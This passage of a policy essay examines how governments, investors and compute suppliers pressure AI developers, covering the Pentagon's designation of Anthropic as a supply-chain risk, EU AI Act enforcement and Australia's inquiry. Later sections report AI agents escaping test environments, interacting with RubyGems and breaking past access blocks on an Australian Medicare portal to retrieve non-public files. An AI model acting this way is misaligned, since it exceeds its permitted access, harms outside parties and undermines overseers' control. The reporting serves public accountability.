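The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, when Hegseth designated Anthropic under two procurement laws. The main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations if it felt someone had crossed its limits. On the morning of 4 March, he wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

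Lin found this email hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. The email fits better with a designation meant to punish Anthropic or get better terms from it.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the sanctions, and its written limits look much like Anthropic's. In July OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts rule out use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI had tightened the surveillance wording in March, after the backlash.

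It is unclear why the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic. It may be because OpenAI's limits add less to existing law. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. If OpenAI's has one, the contract's other terms may mostly restate what the law already forbids.

Another possible reason is who decides disputed cases. Michael complained that, at a December meeting, Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. An officer might accept the same rule more readily if exceptions didn't need a company's approval.

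In a memo to employees published by The Information, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and blamed the administration's hostility partly on Anthropic's failure to support Trump and its support for AI regulation. He may have been biased, since OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's place. But without the full contract, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI won a real concession or only better-sounding wording.

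### What Anthropic stood to lose

The contract would have brought Anthropic at most $100 million a year on average, about 2% of its 2025 revenue. Anthropic estimated in court that the full sanctions would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's maximum annual average.

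The sanctions also worried customers with no military work. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic about the risk of being associated with it. One partner, whose contract was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its Food and Drug Administration work.

Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, because a larger threatened loss strengthened its case. The full loss never occurred, because Lin suspended most of the sanctions after about five weeks. The company's revenue then grew so fast that government lawyers cited the growth as evidence that the designation had not harmed its reputation. Lin gave this argument little weight because the growth came after the suspension.

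The sanctions made L in the p × L rule at least twenty times what it would have been from losing the contract alone, and Anthropic still refused. It may have expected the courts to strike the sanctions down, which would make p small. It may also have valued the two limits, or the loyalty of employees who cared about them, more than what it expected to lose.

### Declining to buy and punishing a supplier

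Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that stopped the government from enforcing the measures before her. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Michael called the decision "a disgrace". But the order didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing supplier (Fortune, 2026).

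In her August ruling, Lin explained the distinction more fully. American courts treat a government differently depending on which of its powers it uses:

- **Contractual power** is the power that any buyer has, such as cancelling a contract or choosing another supplier. A government that objects to a contractor's public statements has some freedom to act on its objection here. Courts weigh its legitimate interests as a buyer against the contractor's right to speak.
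- **Sovereign power** is the power to regulate or penalise people, which ordinary buyers lack. Courts give the government no such allowance when it uses this power to retaliate for speech.

Lin held that the Pentagon and the president had used sovereign power. They had permanently barred Anthropic from all federal work, including work unrelated to national security, and had publicly denounced it as a threat to the country. Hegseth had also told private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic, even on civilian business, which Lin called a "secondary boycott". She reasoned that making a public example of a company goes beyond managing a contract because it works by frightening other companies.

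Lin then found that the government had acted mainly because Anthropic criticised it in public. In the two years both limits had been in place, the Pentagon had praised Claude and raised no concern about Anthropic's trustworthiness. Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute had reached the press, and the government imposed the sanctions the day after Amodei publicly refused to drop the limits. Anthropic had also received no proper notice and no chance to answer the accusations. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient test for contractual power, because the sanctions went so far beyond the risk the Pentagon described.

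Under Lin's reasoning, the Pentagon could have cancelled its $200 million agreement because it disliked the two limits, and Anthropic would have had to accept the loss. She protected the company only from the much larger penalty for arguing about those limits in public.

### The second designation

Anthropic challenged Hegseth's other designation separately, in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit). On 8 April three judges refused to suspend it. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with the supply of AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Under the two courts' orders, Anthropic could work with other federal agencies but not on Pentagon contracts. Defence contractors could use Claude except in their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk.

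In September, after Lin's final ruling, Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). He was correct, because Lin's ruling did not cover the second designation.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The two courts applied different laws (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*), but they also disagreed about the government's motive.

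| | First designation | Second designation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose possible interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court's view of the motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful (25 September) |
| Status in November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

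The majority found it enough that the Pentagon reasonably feared Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

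The majority relied on two incidents that Lin had found unconvincing. In the first, Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin noted that Amodei later told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use.

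The government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a model the Pentagon already had. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority considered it sufficient that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory supply updates. That reasoning would apply to any company that supplies AI models. Anthropic's insistence on the two limits, together with the incidents, set it apart from other suppliers.

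The majority's finding about motive is arguably more worrying for safety commitments than Lin's. Another developer could perhaps keep the same limits safely by staying quiet if the Pentagon acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, but not if it acted because of the limits themselves. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision creates uncertainty for contractors.

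Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

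### The case for the Pentagon

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that letting a supplier forbid lawful uses of its technology gives a few unelected executives a say in military policy. In a democracy, the institute argues, voters choose the people who decide how to use the armed forces, and legislatures and courts decide what those people may lawfully do. It adds that a supplier who can withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

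This concern is partly practical. Commanders lose time if they have to call a company for permission, and they can't rely on a model in a plan if they don't know whether it will refuse an instruction. If several suppliers imposed different conditions, the armed forces would have to keep track of which system they could use for which lawful task.

Government lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect them as it would hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. So the Pentagon must trust the developer to some extent. But this applies to every developer, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

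### The case for Anthropic

A company that declines to sell its product for some purpose leaves the government free to pursue that purpose by other means. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it switch suppliers. That offer is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's claim that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over the Pentagon's operations.

A manufacturer may also understand its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. If a helicopter maker says its aircraft can't fly safely above a certain altitude, nobody thinks it is trying to control military decisions. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare was largely a warning of this kind.

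The surveillance limit is harder to defend this way, because Amodei objected partly that existing law permits too much, and legislatures usually make that judgement. Anthropic can still reply that not everyone has a duty to assist in a practice just because it is lawful.

Being free to choose what it buys doesn't entitle a customer to control what its suppliers buy for unrelated work. The Pentagon asked to change the terms of its own use of Claude, as any customer may, but the sanctions then reached people who were not parties to that negotiation.

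The two sides' arguments are largely compatible as long as the Pentagon can buy a good substitute for Anthropic's models, because it can then control military policy while Anthropic controls its own terms. They conflict much more if no substitute exists, because Anthropic's refusal can then prevent a lawful operation.

In February 2026 the Pentagon was closer to that position than Hegseth's remark about other suppliers suggested. In May, Michael said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor, meaning Anthropic, and that integrating a model into classified systems is slow (Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). This dependence is the government's best reason for considering compulsion, though the Defense Production Act would have addressed it more directly than a designation that banned Claude.

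### What each side had by December

The Pentagon did not get Anthropic to drop the two limits, but it did reduce its dependence on the company. In May, Michael promised that the department would "never again" rely on a single model. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the transition away from Anthropic was almost complete. The Pentagon could have found other suppliers without designating Anthropic a risk.

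The transition took about seven months. Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Michael was still defending the designation on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because of its terms of service, which he said ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two in the court record. He may have been exaggerating, or the two sides may disagree about what the terms mean.

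In the California case, the government argued that it could not trust Anthropic and feared secret changes to Claude even if the company accepted the Pentagon's terms. If that were the problem, Anthropic could not solve it by dropping its limits. But if the problem is Anthropic's usage terms, as Michael told CNBC, the designation gives the company a continuing reason to change them.

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April Amodei discussed its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted public-sector cybersecurity teams could use a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.2, through Amazon's cloud service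 for the US government. Some participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in four months. Agencies had strong reasons to want such a tool, whatever they thought of Anthropic's limits on military use.

### A buyer with the powers of a state

The Pentagon could threaten far more than the value of its own contract because it could also pressure Anthropic's other customers. Trump went further and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. A company has much less control over whether the state prosecutes it than over a lost sale, which it can bargain over.

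A government also has to follow rules that don't bind private buyers. A bank could have dropped Anthropic over Amodei's essays without explaining itself to a judge, but the Pentagon had to produce its files, and Judge Lin treated them as evidence against it.

Other outside parties also supported Anthropic in the dispute. The D.C. Circuit's docket, as reproduced by Clearinghouse, lists briefs from retired military officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group that included several investors who care about social issues. The investors and the employees of rival companies were in effect helping Anthropic keep a safety commitment under government pressure. They may have been as worried about their own freedom as about Anthropic's limits, since the government could use the same powers against them.

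Anthropic may have been better able to resist than most developers. Its revenue was growing quickly, it could afford two lawsuits, and it had built much of its reputation on safety. A smaller developer that earned half its revenue from the military might well have accepted the Pentagon's terms by the deadline. It would then probably have had no reason to sue, so we would know little about the pressure it had faced. Hegseth's statement that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns could mean that they had no similar limits, or that they dropped them without being asked.

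We also don't know how long Anthropic would have held out under the full sanctions. The injunction removed most of the pressure on Anthropic before many customers had time to leave, and the two sides were still exchanging draft contracts on 4 March. With a few more days, or without the public quarrel, they might have agreed on wording that both could claim as a win. If the full D.C. Circuit leaves the September ruling in place, the next developer to negotiate with the Pentagon will know that its usage limits may be enough to exclude it from defence work, and it may decide not to propose them.

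## What can foreign governments obtain from developers based elsewhere?

The Pentagon could use state powers against Anthropic because Anthropic is an American company. Foreign governments have such powers only inside their own borders, and the leading American developers do most of their training and testing in the United States. A foreign government can still set conditions for entering its market or block a product already in use there. It can also offer something a developer wants, such as expert testing, investment or a site for a data centre.

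### How one territory's rules spread

Companies that sell worldwide often find it cheaper to make one version of a product than two, so strict rules in a large market can change what they sell everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the city where the European Union makes most of its rules. She calls it de facto when companies voluntarily apply EU rules abroad, and de jure when other governments copy the rules into their own laws.

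Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for the effect:

- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
- Its government has the institutions and expertise to regulate well.
- That government also wants strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move. European consumers stay where they are, while capital can go elsewhere.
- Companies gain more from a single version than from selling a laxer one in other countries.

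The last condition, which Bradford calls non-divisibility, explains why the effect occurs for some products and not others. Suppose following a European rule outside Europe would cost a developer $50 million a year in lost sales. If a separate European version cost $80 million a year to build and maintain, the developer would follow the rule everywhere, but if it cost only $10 million, the developer would follow the rule only in Europe.

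Few developers would want to train a frontier model twice. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) forecasts that developers of large general models might build in EU requirements by default. Making two versions can require "early forking", where a developer changes a basic feature early in development and then maintains both versions. Much safety work is also hard to confine to one territory. The results of a test for dangerous capabilities apply to the same model wherever it is sold, and better protection against theft benefits everyone whom a stolen copy could harm.

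Developers can more easily vary the features of a finished product by region. In 2024 Meta postponed launching its AI assistant in Europe after Ireland's data protection regulator objected to its plan to train on Europeans' posts, but kept offering it in the United States. The EU's influence abroad should therefore be strongest on how developers test and guard their models, and weakest on what a chatbot will say or when it launches.

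### What the EU has obtained since August 2026

The EU has legal authority over AI developers in its own market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has enforced the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and obtain access to models for evaluation, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU.

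Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue was about $138 million. The same share of its revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion, so its largest possible fine rises at least sevenfold in January 2027, when 2026 becomes the previous financial year.

So far the EU has mainly obtained information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, asking about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about their agents' break-ins, but the office found them insufficient, according to Euronews coverage cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

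In November the office asked both companies how many such incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies do report incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). In May, OpenAI's models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that OpenAI failed to file the report the Act required.

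The European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Neither company is publicly known to have changed a safety commitment because of the EU's questions.

The incidents also fall in the part of the EU's mandate that lawyers dispute most, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her there was no consensus on this because the Act is product law, designed around when a company puts something on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans suggested to Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment.

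If its reading prevails, the Commission will have a legal say in how OpenAI conducts tests in California on a model it plans to sell in Europe. Otherwise, the EU could only use its leverage to persuade OpenAI to isolate its tests better. In either case, better isolation would also benefit Americans, whose own government had not required it.

### National blocks

A single country can act faster than the EU by cutting off a service. The best-known cases concern privacy and sexual images, and the developers' responses varied widely.

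| Country and service | Start of block | What the developer changed | Return of access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy, ChatGPT | 31 March 2023 | Privacy notices, a way to object to training on personal data, age confirmation | 28 April 2023 |
| Italy, DeepSeek | 30 January 2025 | Nothing known that satisfied the order | No agreed return; the website stayed within reach of many users |
| Indonesia, Grok | 10 January 2026 | Limits on sexualised images, written promises to prevent misuse | 1 February 2026, on conditions |
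| Malaysia, Grok | 11 January 2026 | Limits on sexualised images, further safeguards | 23 January 2026 |

In 2023 Italy's data protection authority issued an order against OpenAI, objecting that the company had no legal basis for its mass collection of personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and then met most of the authority's demands within a month. It offered people across Europe its new form for objecting to the use of their data, so the Italian order also had effects in countries that had not issued one. The changes required little of OpenAI, and none affected how it tested its models for dangerous capabilities.

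DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, told the same authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. A company that does little business in a country has little to lose there, and Italy had no other obvious way to put pressure on DeepSeek.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. On 14 January the company announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing for any user worldwide. It also said Grok would stop generating such images in places where they were illegal, which shows how easily a company can vary a product by territory.

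Indonesia and Malaysia deserve only part of the credit. British and Californian authorities had also opened investigations, and the company had restricted image generation to paying users before the first block. The restrictions were incomplete, since Reuters reporters could still obtain sexualised images from Grok in February. The European Commission had opened an investigation in January under another law, the Digital Services Act. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexualised images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

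Blocking access to a service suits harms that officials can see for themselves. A regulator in Jakarta can check a chatbot's filter by typing in a request, but it can't tell from Jakarta whether a foreign developer has properly isolated its test environment.

### The Seoul commitments and British testing

Governments can also obtain promises by inviting companies to make them in public. In May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary, like the promises companies made at the White House in 2023. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes two of the central commitments. Companies would assess risks before and during training as appropriate, and would continue developing a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay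 below set thresholds.

The signatories also agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first half of February 2025, the month of the summit, and xAI published a draft. Four companies are unlikely to have chosen the same two weeks by chance, so the deadline probably prompted them to publish. But the companies wrote their own thresholds, and not every signatory met the deadline.

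Under the commitments, foreign governments are promised less than a developer's own government. Companies promised to share sensitive details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", so a foreign government qualifies only if the developer trusts it. Belfield suggests telling trusted actors, before training begins, how much computing power a model will use, what dangerous capabilities the company expects and who will test the model. This would take little extra work, because a company planning a large training run already has most of the information.

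Britain has earned developers' trust by giving them expert help. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has no legal power to demand a model, but it can offer free testing by specialists in cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The known results are mostly repairs to safeguards. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said it had restructured part of its safeguards after the institute's testers found a general way around them. Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, but the changes they describe are specific, and the weaknesses the institute found were good reasons to make them. The institute is not publicly known to have stopped a release.

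For a time, Britain gained more access through its expertise than the EU did through its law. In May 2026, the British institute was the only European authority that had directly tested Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without securing access, but OpenAI had offered it a new cybersecurity model unprompted.

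The AI Office has since gained the power to demand access, but that may not be enough. The EU waited months to test Mythos because of US export-control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). A foreign evaluator may therefore need agreement from both the developer and its government.

### Gulf money and data centres

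Gulf states have invested in several leading developers. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's AI company. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and Musk's company. In February 2026 Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, announced a $3 billion investment in Musk's company. The funds hold minority stakes and have generally not disclosed their exact size.

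None of these investors is publicly known to have made its funding conditional on a developer strengthening or weakening a safety commitment. Private terms could exist, but state funds usually want returns and a local AI industry, and faster development serves both.

Before Anthropic took most of this money, Amodei warned staff in a July 2025 memo, which Wired published, that investors could gain soft power over a company by raising the prospect of more money in later rounds. He wanted the Gulf states' investment to be purely financial. Microsoft's early dealings with OpenAI suggest that his worry was reasonable, because funding OpenAI in stages gave Microsoft influence that its formal rights did not.

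A country that hosts a data centre has leverage over the developers that use it, because it controls the land and electricity and can send police into the building. OpenAI is a partner in a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, which the local company G42 is building. If OpenAI came to rely on the cluster, the Emirati government could threaten to interrupt its access.

The best-known conditions on these projects came instead from the US government, which controls the export of the chips and wanted assurances that neither chips nor models would reach China. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 came with security assurances to the US and UAE governments. Such terms can make models harder to steal, but they don't oblige a developer to delay or withhold a dangerous model. G42 has signed the Seoul commitments, so it could ask its partners for a safety term that requires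 no more than G42 itself has promised.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia had little of this leverage when it learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. The agent was researching medical spending in June 2026 when it got past the blocks on a statistics portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

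OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company told the government on 10 September by emailing an address that members of the public use to report security flaws. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear, but Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, flew in to apologise. He said OpenAI would notify affected parties of breaches immediately, review tests of its agents going back to November 2025 and monitor the training of new models more closely (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). He also told the committee that a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing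 power now went to improving alignment, roughly the work of making models do what people intend (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

The promise of immediate notification responds directly to Australia's complaint, and an affected government could later check whether OpenAI had kept it, at least for breaches that came to light. The review is harder to credit to Australia, because OpenAI had begun examining past incidents after the attack on Hugging Face and discovered the Medicare breach that way.

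Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email. Australia couldn't demand a remedy for a breach it didn't know about, so its influence depended at first on OpenAI's candour.

The Australian government did not obtain a penalty. Federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the agent had apparently broken no current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to create a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, and to make incident reporting compulsory. It may also make it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI system. Legislation is due in 2027.

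OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The demand was easy to accept because it would bind their competitors too. In Mitchell and his colleagues' terms, Australia was a "dependent" stakeholder, with a legitimate and urgent claim but little power. It is now trying to use the attention it received to obtain a mandate.

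### Shared harms and conflicting interests

The Medicare breach is a good argument for foreign influence. An American company's test affected an Australian public service, and nobody in Australia had any say in how the company ran it. The US government might have required better safeguards, but Trump opposes regulating the industry. Even an American government more willing to regulate would have less reason to consider harm to Australians than harm to Americans. People affected by a test have a claim to a say in it, but a particular government may be pressing for something other than their safety.

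Industrial rivalry may be one reason governments regulate foreign AI developers. Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and European politicians want a stronger domestic AI industry. Bradford responds to a similar accusation about competition cases by noting that other American companies usually benefited most, and that some of them had made the original complaints. For AI safety rules, a better test of protectionism is whether they apply equally to all developers of equally capable models. The AI Act's rules also cover European developers such as Mistral, so any protectionism would have to come from how the Commission enforces them.

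Governments can also use the same leverage to censor. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's answers after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan. A developer that has built a filter for one country's law on sexual images can adapt it for another country's law on insulting the president. But developers can easily limit a filter to one country, so such censorship is less likely to spread than a change in how a developer tests its models, and it most harms the censoring government's own citizens.

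ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects that EU rules spread to countries whose people had no democratic say in them. This is true, and rules written for rich Europeans may be a bad fit for poorer countries. But people in those countries have no vote on OpenAI's policies either. The objection is stronger against a rule that makes a useful product more expensive or unavailable than against one that stops models from breaking into other people's computers.

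The practical obstacle is the developer's home government. The United States can forbid a company to share a model that the EU wants to examine, and it can retaliate against European companies if the EU fines American ones. An EU official conceded to AFP (in a report carried by The New Indian Express) that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers because Europe depends on American technology. The EU's AI Office also had only about 125 staff for all its work, while an analysis cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommends at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

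Smaller countries can reduce this weakness by making demands together, as Emerson's theory of dependence would suggest. In September 2026, Australia joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, 2026). A developer could afford to lose most of those markets individually, but losing all of them would cost far more. To use that leverage, the countries would first have to agree on a specific demand and on what they would do if a developer refused it.

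## What can chip, cloud and app-store companies and insurers do?

Only a few companies can supply chips in the numbers an AI developer needs, and they could in principle put more pressure on it than most governments or customers. A developer can stay out of a small country's market and still sell everywhere else, but it can't train or run a model without chips.

### Why suppliers may have more leverage than buyers

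A large cloud supplier is harder for a developer to replace than a large customer, whose capacity can be sold to someone else. The developer has to find tens of thousands of chips in a market where its rivals are looking for them too. Finding capacity quickly can also be expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, demand for Claude exceeded the capacity Anthropic had contracted for, and the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing power, about half of its total computing bill for the quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors such capacity "costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

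Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it doesn't depend on a single designer. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the leading AI chips of all four. If TSMC refused to make these chips, every major developer would be affected, so customers couldn't switch to an unaffected rival. However, TSMC sells to the chip designers, who would have to pass any safety demands on to the developers.

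A cloud company can also act immediately by disabling an account. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon, so when one supplier enforces its rules, the work may only move to another. A company that sells chips outright has less control, because the chips keep working after the sale.

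### Anthropic's computing contracts

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About 8% of this, $70.7 billion, falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some of the total may never become payable, because about $213.8 billion depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, as Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reported from a filing eight days earlier.

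The amounts below for the three big cloud companies come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and most of the exit terms come from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware).

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | When Anthropic can cancel | Other relationships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach by Google | Investor, reseller, rival |
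| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon | Investor, reseller, rival |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered | Investor, reseller, rival |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 | Rival |

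Anthropic must pay the three cloud companies minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," it told investors in a draft prospectus quoted by CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Anthropic has therefore given up most of its ability to threaten to leave.

The same contracts limit what the suppliers can threaten. If Google withheld capacity over a safety disagreement, it might breach its contract in a way that lets Anthropic cancel. Google has more leverage when Anthropic wants something new, such as earlier delivery or more chips. Anthropic expects to need another $125–150 billion of Google-designed chips between 2028 and 2031.

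SpaceXAI has more freedom, because either side can end its agreements with Anthropic at 90 days' notice from early 2027. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic's average monthly bill for all computing in the third quarter. Musk called the original deal a 180-day lease and said SpaceX wanted to be able to take capacity back if it needed more, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*.

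In February 2026, three months before the computing deal became public, Musk also accused Claude of hating white people, Asians and men, and told Anthropic to "Fix it", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. The deal's reported terms don't connect the supply of computing power to that complaint. If Musk threatened to cancel the deal, he would put a lot of SpaceX's revenue at risk, since Anthropic reportedly provided 34.5% of it in the third quarter. But while chips are scarce, SpaceX could probably find another customer, or use the chips to train its own Grok models, sooner than Anthropic could replace that computing power.

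Broadcom, which leases Google-designed chips to Anthropic, depends on Anthropic in another way. Under one financing deal, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion if Anthropic stopped paying for its leases, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. These chips suit fewer users than Nvidia's, so another customer would be harder to find.

### Do these contracts discourage restraint?

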